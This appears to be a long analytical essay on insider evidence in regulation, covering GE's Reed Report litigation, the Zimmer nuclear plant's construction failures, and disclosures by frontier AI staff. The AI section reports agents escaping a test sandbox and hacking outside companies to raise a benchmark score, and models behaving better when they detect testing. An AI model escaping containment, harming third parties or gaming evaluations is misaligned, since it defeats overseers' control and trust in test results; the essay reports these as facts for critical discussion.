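General Electric asked the board on 30 October to cancel the resulting subpoena. Its procedural complaints were sound. The board had said in June that producing the report would certainly cause delay, and the only change since then was that the hearing had started. The order also covered the whole report, although the intervenors had asked only for the parts that concerned their contentions.

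The company was especially unhappy that the board had chosen the three engineers as readers, and described them as opponents of nuclear power in general and of General Electric's part in it. It doubted that the NRC could punish a consultant for breaking a protective order, and pointed out that disclosure to a competitor could not be undone.

The motion was less convincing in claiming it was "simply inconceivable" that a three-year-old study that was not a safety review could help anyone cross-examine a witness. Glenn Sherwood, who ran the company's safety and licensing operation, swore in a supporting affidavit that the report did not discuss the safety significance of its findings. Identifying the findings that mattered for safety would therefore take a technical assessment, which made it very difficult to separate them from the rest. If Sherwood was right, a summary written by the company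 would have depended heavily on its own judgement, and the intervenors had good reason to want their own engineers to read the original.

### What the intervenors could finally use

The board never ruled on General Electric's motion. Judge Posner (1984), in *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a later lawsuit over the report, recorded that the two sides settled first. The board issued a protective order on 5 January 1979, and General Electric handed over the report the same day. The NRC summarised the terms:

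- the board received the whole report in confidence;
- the intervenors' lawyers received word-for-word extracts that related to their contentions and to the board's own questions;
- the lawyers could look at the full report to check that the extracts were faithful.

According to Posner, the intervenors' consultants could read the extracts too. The board's chairman wrote in a letter (NRC 1980) that the parties' representatives also received the list of 27 issues in confidence. The board used the report to frame questions for closed sessions. Only extracts from the report went into the record of the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later refused a request for the hearing transcripts because they contained proprietary information.

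The intervenors did better than under the company's October offer, because they got the original words instead of a summary and their own side could check them. But they lost the full inspection by the three engineers. Although a lawyer can check whether a passage was copied correctly, it takes an engineer to notice that a passage about, say, water chemistry bears on a contention about cracked pipes, as the board had recognised in October.

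The choice of passages mattered because the list of 27 issues had gaps. In 1987 the NRC found six more safety-significant subjects in the Reed Report that neither General Electric's 1978 status report nor the agency's own staff had highlighted. One was stress corrosion cracking in stainless steel pipes. The intervenors had been questioning a witness about that kind of cracking when they asked for the report, but the list mentioned it only for control rods at one old plant. The extracts may have covered the pipes, since the settlement tied the extracts to the contentions. The board's first order was limited to the 27 issues and could easily have left the pipes out.

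None of this evidence ever contributed to a decision on the plant, because in 1983 the applicants withdrew and the case ended.

### The commissioners' tied vote

Once a government body had a copy, members of the public could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. A man in Tulsa wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for it on 13 February 1979, the month of the closed sessions in that city. A lawyer in Cincinnati asked in March and a reporter for United Press International in August. All three requests came before September 1979, the date the NRC's 1987 history gives for the first one.

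In November the Prairie Alliance, an Illinois group interested in the Clinton plant, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the list of issues, the status report and the extracts. It could identify the first two by the dates of their cover letters because General Electric had described those letters in its public motion to cancel the subpoena.

The chairman of the licensing board refused these requests because of the protective order. By January 1980 the board had asked the commissioners whether it should return the report to General Electric.

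The NRC's accounts of what the commissioners decided on 9 October 1980 seem to conflict. Felton (1980), the head of the agency's records division, told the United Press International reporter that they had been "evenly divided on whether to withhold the Report". The following August, Felton (1981) told another requester that they had decided to make it public. The 1987 history also says they voted to release it.

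Both accounts are right, as Posner explained. An agency could withhold proprietary information if releasing it would either cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the agency to get similar information in future. The NRC then had only four commissioners. They noted their staff's advice that there was no adequate basis for expecting competitive harm, and they split two to two on whether release would make similar information harder to get. Because there was no majority for withholding the report, the NRC ordered its release.

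Posner wrote that the court could not see why a tied vote should favour the person requesting a document, but General Electric had not objected to the practice. The practice probably exists because the act makes release the default, so an agency needs a majority to apply an exception.

General Electric asked for its report back the next day. The NRC refused, and on 17 October the company sued. Two weeks later a federal district court barred any release until it had resolved the case.

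### General Electric v. NRC

The district court eventually upheld the commissioners, and General Electric appealed. In December 1984, Posner held for the appeals court that the report had become an agency record because the NRC had demanded it and received it for use in a formal proceeding. The protective order made no difference, since agencies could otherwise escape the act by stamping documents "classified".

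He also accepted the commissioners' conclusion about future information. The NRC could subpoena what it needed, and a manufacturer that hid safety problems would risk its customers' licences. But he sent the question of competitive harm back to the NRC because the commissioners had given it only one short sentence. They had not mentioned the company's affidavits, and the court could not be sure whether the staff advice they cited was a one-page memorandum by an economist named Messier. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1985), which summarised new decisions on the act, repeated his complaint that some agencies handled such disputes with "excessive casualness".

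Posner thought the commissioners would probably reach the same result once they had written a proper explanation. He noted that General Electric dominated the market and that embarrassment at having criticised its own design was not competitive harm in the legal sense. The report would also soon be ten years old, and he remarked that the company might already have won through delay alone.

In July 1986 the commissioners voted instead to keep the report secret. According to the NRC, they wanted to encourage companies to do similar studies and make sure the agency could see the results. Their change of mind about the agency's access to future information is odd, because the court had upheld their earlier view on that and had asked them to explain their view on competitive harm.

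### How the report became public

The report came out through a lawsuit. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which had become notorious for construction defects, were suing General Electric over the reactor it had supplied. Their claims included strict liability, under which a supplier can be responsible for a defective product without having been careless (*Cincinnati Gas & Elec. Co. v. General Elec. Co.*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, 1986). The two sides exchanged internal documents in discovery, apparently including excerpts from the Reed Report, and some of this material reached a newspaper.

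IRE, an investigative journalists' association, lists 1987 articles in the Cleveland Plain Dealer that cited General Electric reports and memos. According to these documents, the company's engineers had asked it to stop selling certain kinds of reactor because they were unsafe. Some newspaper accounts stated or implied that the NRC had conspired with the company to hide the Reed Report.

On 2 June 1987 the NRC appointed a task group to re-evaluate the report, and the next day Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy sued for its release. On 24 July General Electric published both volumes itself at a press conference, as the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1987) records.

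The Black Fox intervenors and the Zimmer owners both relied on discovery, but the owners had large advantages. They were suing in an ordinary court over a great deal of money, and they did not have to fit their questions to contentions a licensing board had admitted years before. The available accounts do not suggest that any of the three engineers leaked the report.

### The NRC's finding of no new safety issue

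The task group concluded that nothing in the report justified restricting any General Electric reactor, that the report raised no safety issue unknown to the NRC staff, and that plants could keep running while the agency and the industry dealt with the remaining problems. Three of the subjects covered show how much this conclusion leaves unresolved.

Main steam isolation valves close the pipes that carry steam from the reactor to the turbine, to keep radioactive material from escaping that way after an accident. At most plants each valve was allowed to leak no more than 11.5 cubic feet an hour, but tests at some plants found leaks of up to 4,500. The equipment meant to collect the leakage would probably not have worked at such rates. The Reed Report had raised the subject in 1975, but General Electric's 1978 status report left it out.

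The NRC had been studying the valves independently. In 1986 it calculated, using more realistic assumptions, that a valve could leak about 1,500 cubic feet an hour without exposing people outside the plant to more radiation than the rules allowed. That was reassuring, but the figure was well below 4,500. The plants' owners found that the leaks were mostly due to poor maintenance. At Peach Bottom 3 in Pennsylvania, where the valves had typically leaked more than 3,000 cubic feet an hour each, better maintenance brought seven of the eight within the limit and the last one close to it. In 1987 the NRC still described the problem as not fully resolved.

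The report also noted stress corrosion cracking in the stainless steel pipes of several plants, and recommended developing new materials and controlling the water chemistry better. After 1975, inspectors found extensive cracking. The NRC thought the danger was minor because a cracked pipe would leak noticeably before it broke. But it would not rely on that alone, and by 1987 it required special inspections at every operating plant with vulnerable pipes, and repairs or replacements where necessary. General Electric's task force had therefore been right to treat the cracking as a serious problem, whatever its reasons.

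The last example is the evaluation's one "possible exception". The group on electrical systems had advised General Electric to put a single part of the company in charge of the power supplies for all its systems, to keep plants running more of the time. When the NRC later reviewed plants such as River Bend and Perry, it found utilities confused about the boundary between safety-grade and ordinary power in the reactor shutdown system. The NRC believed that following the group's advice would have prevented much of this confusion, and it was considering a wider inquiry. The evaluation's summary does not mention the exception, perhaps because the advice appeared in one of the ten supporting reports and not in the main one.

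The finding is a fairly good answer to the charge that General Electric had concealed some grave danger from its regulator. The NRC was judging its own record, but the task group went through the issues one at a time and cited the studies and rules that had dealt with most of them. The report might still have helped an intervenor in 1978. The NRC staff knew about the leaking valves, but that was of little use to intervenors, who could not see the staff's files. General Electric's witnesses would also have found the opinion that a design needed work much harder to dismiss from nine of the company's senior scientists and engineers than from a critic.

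The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not change its position after the report was published. It later rejected a petition from the Ecology Center of Southern California that cited the report and asked for every General Electric reactor to be fixed or closed.

### Whether disclosure discourages candour

One of General Electric's arguments for secrecy was that disclosure would harm safety. Sherwood swore that a study like Reed's depends on people giving frank opinions, and that publishing these could jeopardise later studies. The NRC staff accepted this in July 1978, writing that disclosure could inhibit "thoughtful self-criticism" by manufacturers. The commissioners adopted much the same reasoning in 1986.

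This worry surely has some merit. An engineer who expects an opponent's lawyer to read a sentence aloud will write it more carefully, or may decide to make the point in conversation instead. Posner replied that the NRC could use subpoenas and its power over licences, but this does not fully answer the worry, because those powers help the agency get existing documents and can't make anyone write frankly.

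The argument still looks weaker than the commissioners thought in 1986. General Electric commissioned the study because it was losing business over unreliable reactors, and it made similar studies of computers, aircraft engines and plastics. It had this reason to examine its products even if outsiders might one day read the results. In the affidavits, Sherwood also did not name any study that a company had cancelled or toned down for fear of disclosure.

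The company compared its position to a rule in negligence cases. If an owner repairs a staircase after an accident, the injured person generally cannot use the repair to prove that the owner was careless, because otherwise owners might put off repairs. But a licensing board has to decide whether a plant will be safe enough to run, not who was to blame for an accident, and the manufacturer's own list of weaknesses is directly relevant to that decision.

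The argument is stronger for documents that companies hand over voluntarily. In a 1987 case before Judge Ginsburg, a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sought reports that a consortium of utilities had prepared and chosen to give to the NRC. The district court had let the NRC withhold them. The consortium could stop sending its reports, whereas General Electric gave up the Reed Report only after a subpoena.

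Secrecy also limited what the NRC itself knew about the report, which the commissioners' stated reason did not take into account. For three years the agency had no copy, and when Congress asked what was in the report, it had to rely on a list the company had drawn up for another purpose. The NRC did not identify the six missing subjects until 1987, after newspapers had forced it to look again.

Showing the report in confidence to people who could understand it would have avoided much of this harm without publicly embarrassing the company's engineers. The board ordered such access in October 1978, and General Electric objected that it could not trust the three engineers to keep the report secret. From early 1979, those three engineers and the intervenors' lawyers had access to confidential extracts. Parts of the report reached the press eight years later, apparently from the company's lawsuit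 with its customers.

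## Site workers' evidence and the Zimmer plant

The Zimmer plant in Ohio, whose owners' lawsuit apparently made parts of the Reed Report public, never produced nuclear power. Workers at the site had reported bad construction and false records, and the NRC eventually stopped the work.

Site workers' evidence differed from the General Electric engineers' judgements about designs. Bridenbaugh's charge about the loads on containments applied to every plant with that type of containment and took engineers years to settle. A site inspector might report that one weld had failed its inspection and that a supervisor had cancelled the paperwork. Anyone with access could check this by looking at the weld and the file. A licensing board could also consider the claim, because it implied that the builders had departed from the approved design.

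### What quality assurance records are for

Cincinnati Gas & Electric, the utility in charge of Zimmer, had held the construction permit since 1972, and its main contractor was the Henry J. Kaiser Company. NRC regulations set eighteen criteria for quality assurance, the system of procedures, inspections and records that a builder uses to show that a plant matches its design. The records for one weld in a pipe might identify the batch of steel, the welder's qualifications and the X-ray of the finished joint. An inspector who found a fault wrote a nonconformance report, which was supposed to stay open until someone repaired the fault or justified leaving it.

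A weld's record matters because a flaw inside the weld may be invisible and later construction may make the weld hard to reach. Even if the weld is sound, without the record nobody can say whether the pipe is made of the specified steel and can bear the specified load, as the plant's safety analysis assumes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982), which halted work at Zimmer, acknowledged that the agency's inspectors could not personally verify everything that might affect safety, so the agency had to be able to rely on the utility.

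A false record can do more damage than a missing one, because people who notice a gap in the files at least know to test the weld. Investigators who find false records also have reason to doubt the accurate ones that the same people produced. Even an honest record may prove little. At Zimmer, ripples that welders had left on some joints masked flaws in the X-rays.

In a September 1983 ruling on the Callaway plant in Missouri, an NRC appeal board said that a pervasive failure of quality assurance might leave too much doubt about a plant as a whole to license it, even if the utility had corrected every known error. The Miami Valley Power Project quoted the ruling in *MVPP's Petition for Reconsideration of September 15, 1983 Order* (1983).

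### Two investigations

Thomas Applegate, an investigator who had written reports on the Zimmer site, took his allegations to the NRC, including that some welds were unacceptable. The agency's regional office near Chicago looked into them and reported on 7 July 1980. Applegate was not satisfied and turned to the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that represents whistleblowers. In its *Request for an Investigation Pursuant to 5 USC §1206(b)(7)*, the group accused the NRC's investigator, Gerald Phillip, of mismanagement and abuse of authority. It asked the Special Counsel, a federal official who handled such complaints, to make the NRC's chairman respond.

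The NRC's own auditor then reviewed Phillip's work. The auditor's report of 7 August 1981 called the investigation unsatisfactory and found that the regional office had wrongly rejected the allegation about the welds, according to the Miami Valley Power Project (1982), the citizens' group that opposed Zimmer's licence. Phillip objected in *Comments on OIA Report on the Adequacy of IE Investigation* that the auditors had misunderstood his job. He said he had not set out to vindicate or discredit Applegate, and he did not think the main purpose of an investigation was to prove an accuser literally right or wrong.

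This has some merit, since a regulator should care more about the plant than about the accuser. But when somebody says particular welds are bad, examining them is a good way to learn about the plant. According to a memorandum in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, the regional office later conceded that its inspections and investigations had missed significant problems, though it denied any intent to do a poor job or hide the failure.

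In 1983 the NRC's chairman ordered an inquiry into whether the auditor's office had reviewed Phillip's investigation in good faith. The Miami Valley Power Project said that James Cummings, who ran the office, had cut important sections from the published report and later denied that they existed. The commissioners removed him that September in a three-to-two vote.

The regional office had started investigating again by the time the auditor reported. In January 1981 it sent an investigator, James McCarten, to the site with an NRC inspector to check four allegations from a former quality control inspector. McCarten later described the assignment in testimony to the NRC, saying that one allegation concerned an unjustified firing. On 26 February Applegate and a Government Accountability Project lawyer, Thomas Devine, met the regional director, James Keppler, and seven other NRC officials. The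 Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting February 26, 1981* (1981) lists those present.

This second investigation found a widespread breakdown in the utility's management of the project, with violations of twelve of the eighteen criteria. In November 1981 the NRC proposed a fine of $200,000 for an inadequate quality assurance programme, false records, and intimidation and harassment of inspectors. The utility paid the fine the following February.

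Investigators studied 26 of more than 1,000 nonconformance reports, in which inspectors had recorded faults, that Kaiser or the utility voided between 1978 and 1981. They concluded that 25 of the 26 should not have been voided. These figures come from the intervenors' summary of the investigation, which is attached to a memorandum by the NRC's general counsel, Bickwit (1982), in *Review of Licensing Board Order Which Raises Sua Sponte Issues*. The 26 may not have been typical, so the finding does not show that nearly all of the thousand were wrongly voided.

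Keppler called the quality assurance programme "totally out of control". According to the Miami Valley Power Project, he told the commissioners in June 1982 that his office had not recognised that separate faults, bad records and complaints of harassment were symptoms of one failing system. A common weakness of site workers' evidence is that a regulator who closes the complaints one at a time may never notice the pattern.

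The utility had meanwhile agreed to ten corrective actions, which Keppler's office confirmed in a letter of 8 April 1981. It would hire more quality assurance staff, keep Kaiser's inspectors independent of its construction managers and repeat every inspection Kaiser made from then on. It also set up a programme to check the quality of the completed work. The utility's president admitted to an NRC advisory subcommittee that there had been inadequacies but said he firmly believed they were over.

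### Eight contentions

The Miami Valley Power Project, an intervenor since 1976, asked the licensing board to admit eight new contentions on 18 May 1982, when the hearing on Zimmer's operating licence was almost over. It claimed, among other things, that the finished plant did not match the final design, that nobody could trace some of the materials, that managers had retaliated against inspectors and that the utility lacked the character and competence to run a reactor. For evidence, it cited the NRC's reports, internal company documents, and affidavits and interviews from current and former workers. It planned to ask the board to conceal the names of some witnesses who still worked for the utility.

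The utility replied that the contentions were far too late and contained nothing new. It also attacked the group, whose members had once come from Dayton and now came from Cincinnati. According to the intervenors' reply in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, the utility called the group a "facade" for others and the motion merely a vehicle for the Government Accountability Project to delay the plant.

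The NRC staff, unusually, supported the intervenors. They told the board that the construction defects might be serious enough to justify denying the licence.

On 15 July the board largely agreed with the utility about the rules. The intervenors had said they had recently learned new facts, but not which facts or when they had learned them. They had not explained why they had waited since November, when the NRC's findings came out, and a hearing on the contentions would clearly cause delay. The board still admitted all eight contentions, using its power to raise serious safety matters itself. It thought a full public airing would strengthen both the quality assurance programme and public confidence.

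The commissioners reversed this on 30 July. They agreed that the issues were serious, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's digest of the ruling, that alone could not justify reopening a closed record when the intervenors had not met the legal tests and the agency was already investigating and monitoring the problems. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote separately that a hearing was not the most efficient method but would be needed until the agency handled quality assurance better.

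On 20 August, the intervenors asked the commissioners to reconsider, this time with many more documents. They explained that they had given the board only as much evidence as they thought it needed. The utility, Cincinnati Gas & Electric, objected in *Applicants' Answer to Miami Valley Power Project's Petition for Reconsideration* (1982) that a party could not hold back evidence and produce it after losing. This was a fair complaint, because the board could not have judged evidence it had not seen.

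The utility's other main argument was that a hearing would only repeat the staff's work. This was less convincing because the staff had asked for the hearing, and they supported the intervenors again in September. The petition still failed. A year later the board refused a renewed motion, so it never heard evidence on the eight contentions.

Unlike the Pilgrim intervenors, those at Zimmer had plenty of evidence specific to their plant, but they brought it too late.

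### The halt in November 1982

The intervenors had also petitioned the NRC on 20 August to suspend construction, a request that did not depend on the licensing board. They quoted figures that Keppler had recently sent to Representative Morris Udall, showing what the utility's new checks had found:

| Items inspected | Number inspected | Number that failed to conform in some way |
|---|---|---|
| Connections at the feet of cable trays | 259 | 253 |
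| Steel beams in the drywell | 161 | 93 |
| Steel beams near the control rod drives | 106 | 39 |
| Structural steel beams in the control room | 208 | About 150 |

The figures show that inspectors had missed or tolerated a great many faults during construction. Even a trivial departure from a drawing can make a beam nonconforming, so the number of dangerous beams cannot be worked out from these figures.

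The staff briefed the commissioners on 28 October. On 10 November the utility offered to bring in new project management, stop some of the repairs and pay for an independent review. Two days later the commissioners voted three to two to suspend all safety-related construction immediately.

A majority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described Zimmer as a plant "of indeterminate quality". By the end of September the utility had identified about 4,200 nonconformances and decided what to do about only some 800. The NRC had found welders' qualification records inadequate, and about 100 welders then working at the site had to requalify. Workers were repairing about 70 per cent of the structural welds before anyone had finished checking the steel, so they might have been laying new metal over bad steel.

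The two dissenters did not deny that Zimmer had problems. John Ahearne agreed with the substance of the order but would have let the utility respond before the halt took effect. Thomas Roberts called the order primarily punitive. He pointed out that the plant was about 98 per cent complete, that the utility's own programme was finding the faults, and that most of the NRC's findings were administrative or procedural.

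Roberts was right that the utility was by then finding most of the defects itself, and the order gave it little credit for this. His distinction between procedural and physical faults is weaker. Nobody could be sure that a fault was only procedural until someone had checked the steel, and repairs were going ahead before the checks were complete. The 98 per cent figure measured only how much the builders had installed, so it offered little reassurance if nobody could confirm that the work was sound.

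### Why the workers' evidence carried weight

The order's history of the case began with allegations by present and former site workers and the Government Accountability Project. Few of the defects it listed came directly from those allegations, and most came from reinspections that the utility had agreed to after the NRC confirmed enough of the workers' charges. Once the workers had told investigators where to look, the case no longer depended on the workers' credibility.

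This made it hard to dismiss the evidence as the opinion of nuclear power's opponents, the way General Electric had dismissed its former engineers' evidence. The number of beams that failed inspection did not depend on the motives of Applegate or his lawyers. Inspectors from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, who had been at the site since March 1982 at Ohio's request, reported findings generally consistent with the NRC's.

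The law also made the case simpler, because the utility's construction permit required it to follow the eighteen criteria. The NRC could therefore act on a violation without first proving that a pipe would break. General Electric had often answered its former engineers by pointing to safety margins, but at Zimmer that argument would have required reliable records of what the builders had installed.

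The workers' evidence succeeded only because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used its own inspectors and its power to stop construction. The intervenors still had very little control over what happened next. In December 1982 they asked for a consultant, paid for by the NRC or the utility, to monitor the utility's compliance with the order. The NRC refused, ruling that it could not legally spend its funds on intervenors' consultants or make the utility pay for them.

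### The end of the nuclear project

The order allowed the utility to finish Zimmer once it had obtained an independent review of its management and the NRC had approved its plans for checking and completing the plant. But the cost of finishing the plant ended the project. On 30 September 1983 the engineering company Bechtel told the owners that completion would take another two to three years and bring the total cost to between $2.8 billion and $3.5 billion, up from the previous estimate of $1.7 billion.

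By then the utility's two partners were worried about their own finances. Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* reported that a rating agency had downgraded all three companies, and that the partners had asked a court to decide who would be liable if the project collapsed. According to the magazine, the utility had skimped on quality control to keep costs down. The intervenors said internal documents showed that the utility had repeatedly refused Kaiser's requests for more quality assurance staff from 1973 onwards. The utility denied keeping Kaiser short of staff.

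On 21 January 1984 the three owners announced that they would stop building Zimmer as a nuclear plant and try to convert it to burn coal. The immediate reason was cost, but much of the extra cost was presumably for checking and repairing work that the builders should have done properly and recorded accurately the first time.

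## What frontier AI staff have disclosed

At Zimmer, a worker's charge about a weld carried weight because an inspector could examine the weld. People who doubt a frontier AI company's safety claims can likewise test its models, since the company sells access to them, but they see little of what happened before a model went on sale. Staff have described some of it in resignation posts, interviews, a lawsuit and an open letter, though much of what they have said so far is opinion.

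### What outsiders can learn unaided

Outside researchers can test a released model for as long as they have funding. For example, the CyberGym and ExploitGym tests measure whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by AI company employees, Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote that agents can now do this.

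Companies also publish results from their own tests in system cards, and some are unflattering. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Anthropic admitted in its safety report on a model released in February 2026 that the model had "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including some help with chemical weapons. But companies do not publish a system card for every model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

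Companies also report some accidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The public learned this without anyone having to resign, but the hack had outside victims who could have announced it themselves. A company could much more easily keep quiet about an escape that harmed nobody outside it.

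Anyone can also compare successive versions of a company's published promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control the risks, as The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted. Readers can see that the pledge is gone, but not who inside the company argued for keeping it.

An outsider usually has no way to find out:

- how a company's unreleased models behave;
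- how long the testers had with a model;
- whether anyone objected to a release and lost the argument;
- which security lapses the company kept to itself;
- how much computing power the safety teams actually received.

Many employees do not know these things either. One former OpenAI employee told a journalist in 2025 that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised to do, whether it had done it or who was working on it.

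### Resignations as public judgements

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024).

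Leike's post was mostly judgement, but he also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a fact he was in a position to know. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, and Fortune later reported that the team never got that share. Challengers already knew about the promise, but they needed insiders to learn that the company had not kept it.

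Two resignations in February 2026 provided less evidence to investigate. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, though NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, overstated his role. His footnoted two-page letter described a world in peril from several connected crises and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry. Like Gregory Minor's 1976 letter to General Electric, Sharma's was evidently sincere, but published accounts of it don't mention a decision, test or product that anyone could check.

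Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that users had confided in the chatbot as they had in nothing before, and that advertising would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules. OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence answers. Hitzig's argument was specific and quite plausible, but any economist could have analysed these incentives from outside the company, and her position mainly helped the argument get attention.

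Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March over an agreement to make the company's models available on secure Defense Department systems. She said OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining the limits, and that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". A spokesperson replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The spokesperson was addressing the deal's content rather than Kalinowski's complaint about haste. Challengers could therefore use her statement to ask who had reviewed the terms and for how long.

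The most widely read resignation came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Coxon then told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that competition would make it cut corners later. He reported no misconduct at the company, so "whistleblower" overstates his role. His most concrete remark was that models can detect when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them. If a model behaves better under test, the results in a system card may be too reassuring. But companies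 had already published evidence of this behaviour, so Coxon mostly confirmed that it was now routine.

A reply from inside Anthropic was more useful evidence than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He put the chance of the catastrophe Coxon feared at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, had said in January 2025 that no AI company had a solution to alignment (Nolan, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, 2025), but he had already left OpenAI, while Hubinger was conceding the point about his current employer and his own field. Hubinger's reply resembles the concessions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1972, except that he was not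 under oath and nobody could make him answer further questions.

Hubinger presented the 10 per cent figure as a personal view and wrote "I personally think", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Korea Times soon attributed the estimate to Anthropic in a summary printed above a news agency's report. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), classed the resignation itself as an AI incident or hazard, although it involved no action by an AI system. The entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

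A week later, two researchers who had just left Google DeepMind gave similar warnings. Bilal Chughtai thought that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research. Josh Engels, who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as people, thought that it could cause serious harm within five years. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported both departures, and *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (Hindustan Times, 2026) took its headline from Engels. Challengers learned that the worry extended to a third company but got no new facts about Google's models.

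### How much a resignation proves

People often leave AI companies for ordinary reasons. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most current language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) treated both moves as part of a contest for talent.

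Fortune (2026) published figures from Zeki, which tracks such moves. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. The ratio in the same report was 3 to 1 for Meta in 2025, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 22 to 1 for Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The fall at DeepMind does not necessarily show a loss of confidence among staff, because the ratio also drops when a company hires fewer people. Most of these leavers, whatever they thought of Google, went on to build frontier models for a competitor.

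Outsiders cannot always tell whether a departure is a protest. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after a reorganisation put the safety teams under a vice-president for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would involve safety work earlier and more directly in decisions about models. Critics replied that safety teams inside a research division have less power to delay a product. The Next Web reported both arguments but no complaint from Heidecke. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, also left that summer. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he welcomed Dean's departure as honouring a pledge Dean had made in 2018, but he noted that no public information linked the departure to Google's military contract.

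After the resignations of February 2026, Tech Brew doubted that much would come from employees "who gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". This is a little unfair to Hitzig, who had named a product and a policy. But the doubt has a sound basis, because a resignation is evidence that a company is careless only if it is more likely at a careless company than at a careful one. When fear of AI is common across the industry, even a careful company with thousands of employees will lose some frightened ones. Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety at the company he resigned from.

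A person's financial interests are some evidence of their sincerity. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Leike went on to work for Anthropic, a direct competitor of the company he had criticised. Neither giving up money nor joining a competitor shows whether a person's claims are correct. Financial interests also matter for people who stay, whose silence may be partly due to shares they would lose.

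Several departures from one kind of job can be better evidence than a single letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. An outsider could not have counted them, because the company does not publish who works on what. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the turnover in the rest of OpenAI, and Kokotajlo was one of those who had left.

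### The letter of July 2026

Most of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still in their jobs, so nobody could attribute their warning to a quarrel with a former employer. The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, and an early version of its website listed 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

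These reasons are not equally valuable as testimony. The signatories were very well placed to report what the leading companies believed, since they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They could only forecast whether control would fail. The more than one thousand signatures are also not separate observations, because the signatories work together, read the same papers and agreed to a statement that somebody else may have drafted. Nobody recorded how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign.

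The personal comments are closer to individual testimony. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities he still found the recent pace of progress "a shock". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up, because new models that raised the stakes were arriving every couple of weeks. Neither disclosed a test result, and perhaps neither could have without breaching confidentiality.

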